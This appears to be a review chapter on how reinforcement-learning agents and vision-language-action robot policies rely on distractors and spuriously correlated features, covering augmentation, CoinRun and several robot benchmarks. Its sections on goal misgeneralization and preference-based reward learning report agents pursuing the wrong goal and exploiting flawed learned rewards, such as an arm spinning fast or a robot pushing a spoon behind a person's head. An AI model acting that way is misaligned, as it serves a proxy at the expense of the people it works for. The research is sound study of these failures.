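Suppose the oracle agent earns 900 and two other agents each earn 400 with held-out videos. The first earns 850 with its training videos, so it has learned the task and probably needs more varied videos. The second earns only 420 with its training videos, so new videos barely lower its score, and the problem lies in how it learns. Some studies, such as *MaDi*, instead train on clean images and test with distractors. That measures how an agent copes with a change it had no chance to learn about, so a low score doesn't show whether the agent can learn with distractors present.

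Unseen distractors can differ from the training distractors to varying degrees. New draws of independent Gaussian noise test very little, because the agent already saw new values at every training step. A new video is a harder test, and a new kind of distractor is usually harder still. The experimenter should assign each video entirely to training or testing, since neighboring frames are nearly identical, and keep a third set of videos for choosing settings.

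An agent may also do worse on the held-out distractors because they are more difficult. To check, the experimenter can train another agent on them directly. If that agent does no better than the one that never trained on them, their novelty did not cause the drop in performance.

### A weight that costs nothing in training

A linear policy shows how an agent can do perfectly in training and still depend on a distractor. Let the correct action be 2s, where s is the relevant reading, and let the policy compute

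```
action = w₁s + w₂x + b
```

Suppose a policy outputs w₁s + w₂x + b, where s is the relevant feature and x is the distractor, and the correct output is 2s. If x equals 1 throughout training, every policy with w₁ = 2 and w₂ + b = 0 is perfect in training, including one with w₂ = 5 and b = −5. If x changes to 3 at test time, that policy outputs 2s + 15 − 5, which is too high by 10. For any of these policies, the error is w₂ times the change in x.

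Training does not reduce w₂ to zero. Because x is always 1, gradient descent changes w₂ and b by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. If they start at 0.4 and 0, they end at 0.2 and −0.2. If x had always been 0, w₂ would have stayed at 0.4.

A fixed background contains thousands of such inputs. If 6,656 background pixels each keep a random weight of about 0.01 and each pixel changes independently by about 1, the output typically shifts by 0.01 · √6,656, or about 0.8.

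A penalty on squared weights only partly solves the problem. If x was always 0 during training, the penalty shrinks w₂ to zero. But if x was always 1 and the correct action is 2s + 4, w₂ and b must add up to 4. The penalty is smallest when both are 2, so it favors using the distractor.

Now let x vary around 1 with variance v, independently of s. If s has mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is

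```
(w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ + b)² + v · w₂²
```

The last term is zero only if w₂ is zero. Varying the distractor during training therefore penalizes using it, and the penalty grows with the amount of variation.

### Observational overfitting

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that overfit to parts of the observation that do not matter to the task. Their first example was the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They rewarded agents for moving right through 47 training levels, then tested them on 11 new ones. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which advance as the agent progresses.

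A saliency map alone is weak evidence, but two interventions supported this one. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target score of 5,000 in training. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test score from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues gave agents two encodings of the state. One was the same in every environment, and the other used a new random matrix in each. Agents could act well in training with either one, but only the first could help them in a new environment.

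They solved a one-step version exactly. The best action cancels the state, and the cost is half the squared length of what remains. If the policy starts with zero weights and trains on m environments whose random encodings do not overlap, it cancels m/(m + 1) of the state through the stable encoding and the rest through the random ones. In a new environment, about 1/(m + 1) of the state remains, or half after training on one environment and an eleventh after ten.

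Random starting weights are more harmful, for the same reason as in the linear example. With 10 state dimensions, 1,000 dimensions in the changing encoding and starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an expected cost of about 50 after ten training environments, compared with 5 for doing nothing. Nearly all of the 50 comes from starting weights that training did not change. With 100 environments, the expected cost falls to about 1.

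Larger networks did not necessarily overfit more. When Song and colleagues gave three image networks only the changing encoding in a simple control problem, the smallest could memorize 30 environments, but the largest could not memorize two. The largest also did best on new environments in their other image tests.

### Augmentation and varied backgrounds

Image augmentation creates variation artificially. The training program alters an image o with some transformation t, such as a crop, and keeps the learning target the same. This trains the critic to satisfy

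```
Q(t(o), a) ≈ Q(o, a)
```

Every transformation therefore carries an assumption about what is irrelevant.

| Change in training | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop | The edges of the picture do not matter | The crop removes the target |
| Random colors | Color does not matter | The robot must pick up the red cup |
| A blended photograph | The task remains visible beneath it | The photograph hides a small object |
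| A mirror image | Left and right are interchangeable | The correct action changes direction |
| Many real backgrounds | Backgrounds do not indicate the right action | Each task has its own room |

Augmentation requires the experimenter to specify what is irrelevant, while varied backgrounds leave the agent to learn this from the data. Some methods try to infer which features are irrelevant. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes TLDA, which identifies task-relevant pixels by their large Lipschitz constants and alters only the others. A Lipschitz constant measures how sharply an output can respond to changes in its input. If the agent already relies on a distractor, such as the Sonic scoreboard, TLDA might classify that distractor as important and fail to augment it.

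There is good evidence that augmentation helps with new distractors. In *MaDi*'s tests, blended photographs more than doubled the return with unseen videos, even without the mask. *Augmentron* (2026) reports that, on physical robots, replacing half of the real training data with the same amount of visually altered data raised success with unfamiliar distractors from 18.0% to 45.3%, with 150 trials per condition. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 17 to 37 percentage points. Success in familiar scenes also rose, from 66.7% to 76.7%.

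The benefit can extend beyond the changes used in training. In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025), policies trained with one type of visual variation still did reasonably well with another. They did much worse when the table was at a different height, which changes how the robot has to move.

Augmentation also makes learning harder. It enlarges the set of observations the agent has to learn from, so the agent needs more experience (*DeGuV*, 2025). Strong augmentation can destabilize Q-learning, and *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the SVEA method was designed to reduce this problem. Removing a background pattern everywhere can also lower performance in familiar scenes, because the same pattern may be a misleading cue in one setting and part of the task in another (*Disentangling Spurious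 Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, 2026).

### Features correlated with reward

The distractors so far have mostly varied independently of the task. If x instead always equals s in training, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 are perfect during training, and gradient descent from zero sets both weights to 1. If s is 1 and x is −1 at test time, the policy then outputs 0 instead of 2.

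The agent may rely mainly on the wrong input if that input is easier to use. If x is three times as large as s, gradient descent ends with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.6, so x supplies 90% of the action. The correlation between x and s does not shrink with more episodes of the same kind, as a chance correlation would.

Passing a test with independent distractors therefore does not predict passing one with correlated features. When x varies independently in the training data, the term v · w₂² penalizes any weight on it, so a good learner with enough data will remove that weight. When x always matches s, the data contain no evidence about which of them matters. A learner can then fit the data perfectly and still rely on x, depending on which solutions the network and training algorithm favor.

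### The moved coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test agents on levels they had not played. The agent starts at the far left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles and enemies on the way.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with the coin at the end of the level and then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had coped with varied new levels and failed only when the coin was no longer at the end.

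An agent can hit the coin by accident, so its score on this test is easy to misread. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an invisible coin, and their agent did somewhat better than one that ignored the coin completely.

They also tested the critic on 950 images. Its values were highest near the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor had learned something slightly different from the critic. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases, although the critic gave the highest value to standing beside it.

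Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and these agents kept heading for the upper right corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

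Agents can also learn shortcuts other than position. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong, because the training reward was consistent with either color or shape as the goal. The experimenter has to decide whether color or shape defines the task and include examples that separate the two.

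### Rewards learned from preferences

Correlated features can also mislead a reward model that learns from preferences. If the model predicts total rewards of r(A) and r(B) for clips A and B, it gives the probability that a person prefers B as

```
exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
```

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, then trained agents to maximize the learned rewards.

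| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models passed a held-out test but still produced bad policies. The held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of behavior as the training comparisons, so they contained the same correlations. In the Reacher data, higher speed was correlated with slightly higher reward. The agent learned to fold its arm and spin much faster than any arm in the training clips. The learned reward assigned this behavior a score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for an agent trained on the true reward, so poor optimization did not cause the failure.

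Removing joint angles and velocities from the Reacher reward model's inputs drastically improved the policy, which got worse almost in proportion to how many of them were left in. The reward function doesn't depend on these features, but the agent needs them to control its arm, so the experimenter should hide them only from the reward model.

Filtering did not help with feeding, because the reward model's error came from a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In nearly all the training clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned that moving farther in that direction was always better, so the robot moved the spoon toward and even behind the person's head. Correcting this requires clips in which the spoon overshoots the mouth.

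### Large pretrained robot policies

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They typically start from a network trained on large amounts of images and text, then learn from recorded robot demonstrations. Most of the policies below learned by imitation, so researchers report how often the policies complete a task instead of their return.

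*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such policies in simulation. New background textures reduced success from 97.1% to 92.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 94.2% to 78.5% for π0, and from 76.5% to 25.3% for the older OpenVLA. The researchers also added objects from a collection of 416 that the policies had not seen. This lowered success only marginally for five of the ten policies, including π0. Moving the target object lowered it much more.

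*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) looked more closely at added objects, testing six policies. Some conditions added an object resembling the target. In the hardest condition, a competing object took the target's usual place. The table shows success rates for three of the policies, with 400 trials per condition.

| Policy | Normal scene | Same color as target | Same shape | Same category | In target's usual place |
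|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 22.3% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 94.0% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 14.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 92.8% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 4.3% |

Objects that resembled the target did little harm, but the policies often reached for whatever object was in the target's usual place. This resembles the CoinRun failure, in which agents went to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training, even when the coin was elsewhere. On a physical robot, the same change reduced π0.5's success from 100% to 10% on one task and to 0% on another, with ten trials for each condition.

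Another condition in *LIBERO-VPro* put an object in the arm's path, which also sharply reduced success. That object is not a distractor as defined here, because it changes which movements are possible.

Colors caused more trouble for a physical robot in *WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026). With the target in roughly its usual place, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of trials with one other object of the same color, but in only 20.8% with six. With six objects of the same shape but different colors, it succeeded in 77.8%. The number of objects may partly explain why these results disagree with *LIBERO-VPro*. Another possible reason is that most of the distractors had been targets in other training episodes, so the robot had to use the instruction to tell them apart, and it seems to have relied mainly on the color.

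Backgrounds can play the same role as position. If every demonstration of one task comes from one room, the room identifies the task and the policy can ignore the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that some pretrained networks were substantially more susceptible to such shortcuts than others. Their adversarial training method, task scrubbing, often eliminated the shortcuts they tested.

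### Effects of scale and varied data

Large pretrained policies seem to cope better with visual changes. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller policy without pretraining, on 100 demonstrations per task. On one-arm tasks, visual changes reduced average success by 7.7% for π0.5 and 28.6% for ACT. On two-arm tasks, the reductions were 9.9% and 29.1%.

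The comparison does not show whether pretraining or size was responsible, because π0.5's vision network has about 400 million parameters and ACT's about 11 million. π0.5's success rate also had less room to fall, since it completed only 21.2% of the unchanged one-arm tasks, compared with 29.2% for ACT.

Policies tested on physical robots differ in how well they handle unseen distractors. In *CLAP* (2026), π0.5 completed 56.7% of tasks with changed backgrounds, lighting or objects, while UniVLA completed 16.7%. The paper suggests that UniVLA's reconstruction objective made it encode unnecessary visual detail. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), adding a carrot to the scene reduced OpenVLA's success at picking up a knife from 36% to 12%. A version trained to preserve more of its pretrained representation did better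 in both scenes, but its success still fell from 64% to 36%.

Varied demonstrations also help. Kabir and colleagues used one robot to rearrange the objects on a table while another repeated the task. Training on 480 of these episodes instead of 16 manual demonstrations raised π0.5's success with 11 distractors from 1 of 24 trials to 16 of 24. The amount and variety of data increased together, so either could explain the gain. The test objects had also appeared in training, so this result concerns new arrangements of familiar distractors.

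The same experiment included MT-ACT, a policy trained from scratch. With all 480 episodes, adding the 11 distractors reduced its successes from 11 to 7, while π0.5's fell from 23 to 16. Pretraining roughly doubled the number of successes, but the share that remained after adding distractors was similar, at 64% for MT-ACT and 70% for π0.5. With so few trials, a real difference in robustness could easily have gone undetected.

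Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% in scenes with changed camera positions, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% in scenes with added or moved objects. The same automated system produced the training data and the test scenes, so the policy had been trained on similar kinds of change.

Training at larger scale and on more varied data has made policies more robust to many new backgrounds and added objects, but it has not stopped them from relying on correlated features. For example, a policy trained on thousands of backgrounds can still associate its target with one place on the table.

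To test for that association, an experimenter needs to compare moving the target with and without putting another object in its old place. *LIBERO-VPro* made both changes at once, so its lowest scores combine the difficulty of reaching a new position with the robot's tendency to go for the wrong object. The comparison would separate these effects. Recording which object the robot touches would also show whether it failed to grasp the right object or grasped the wrong one.
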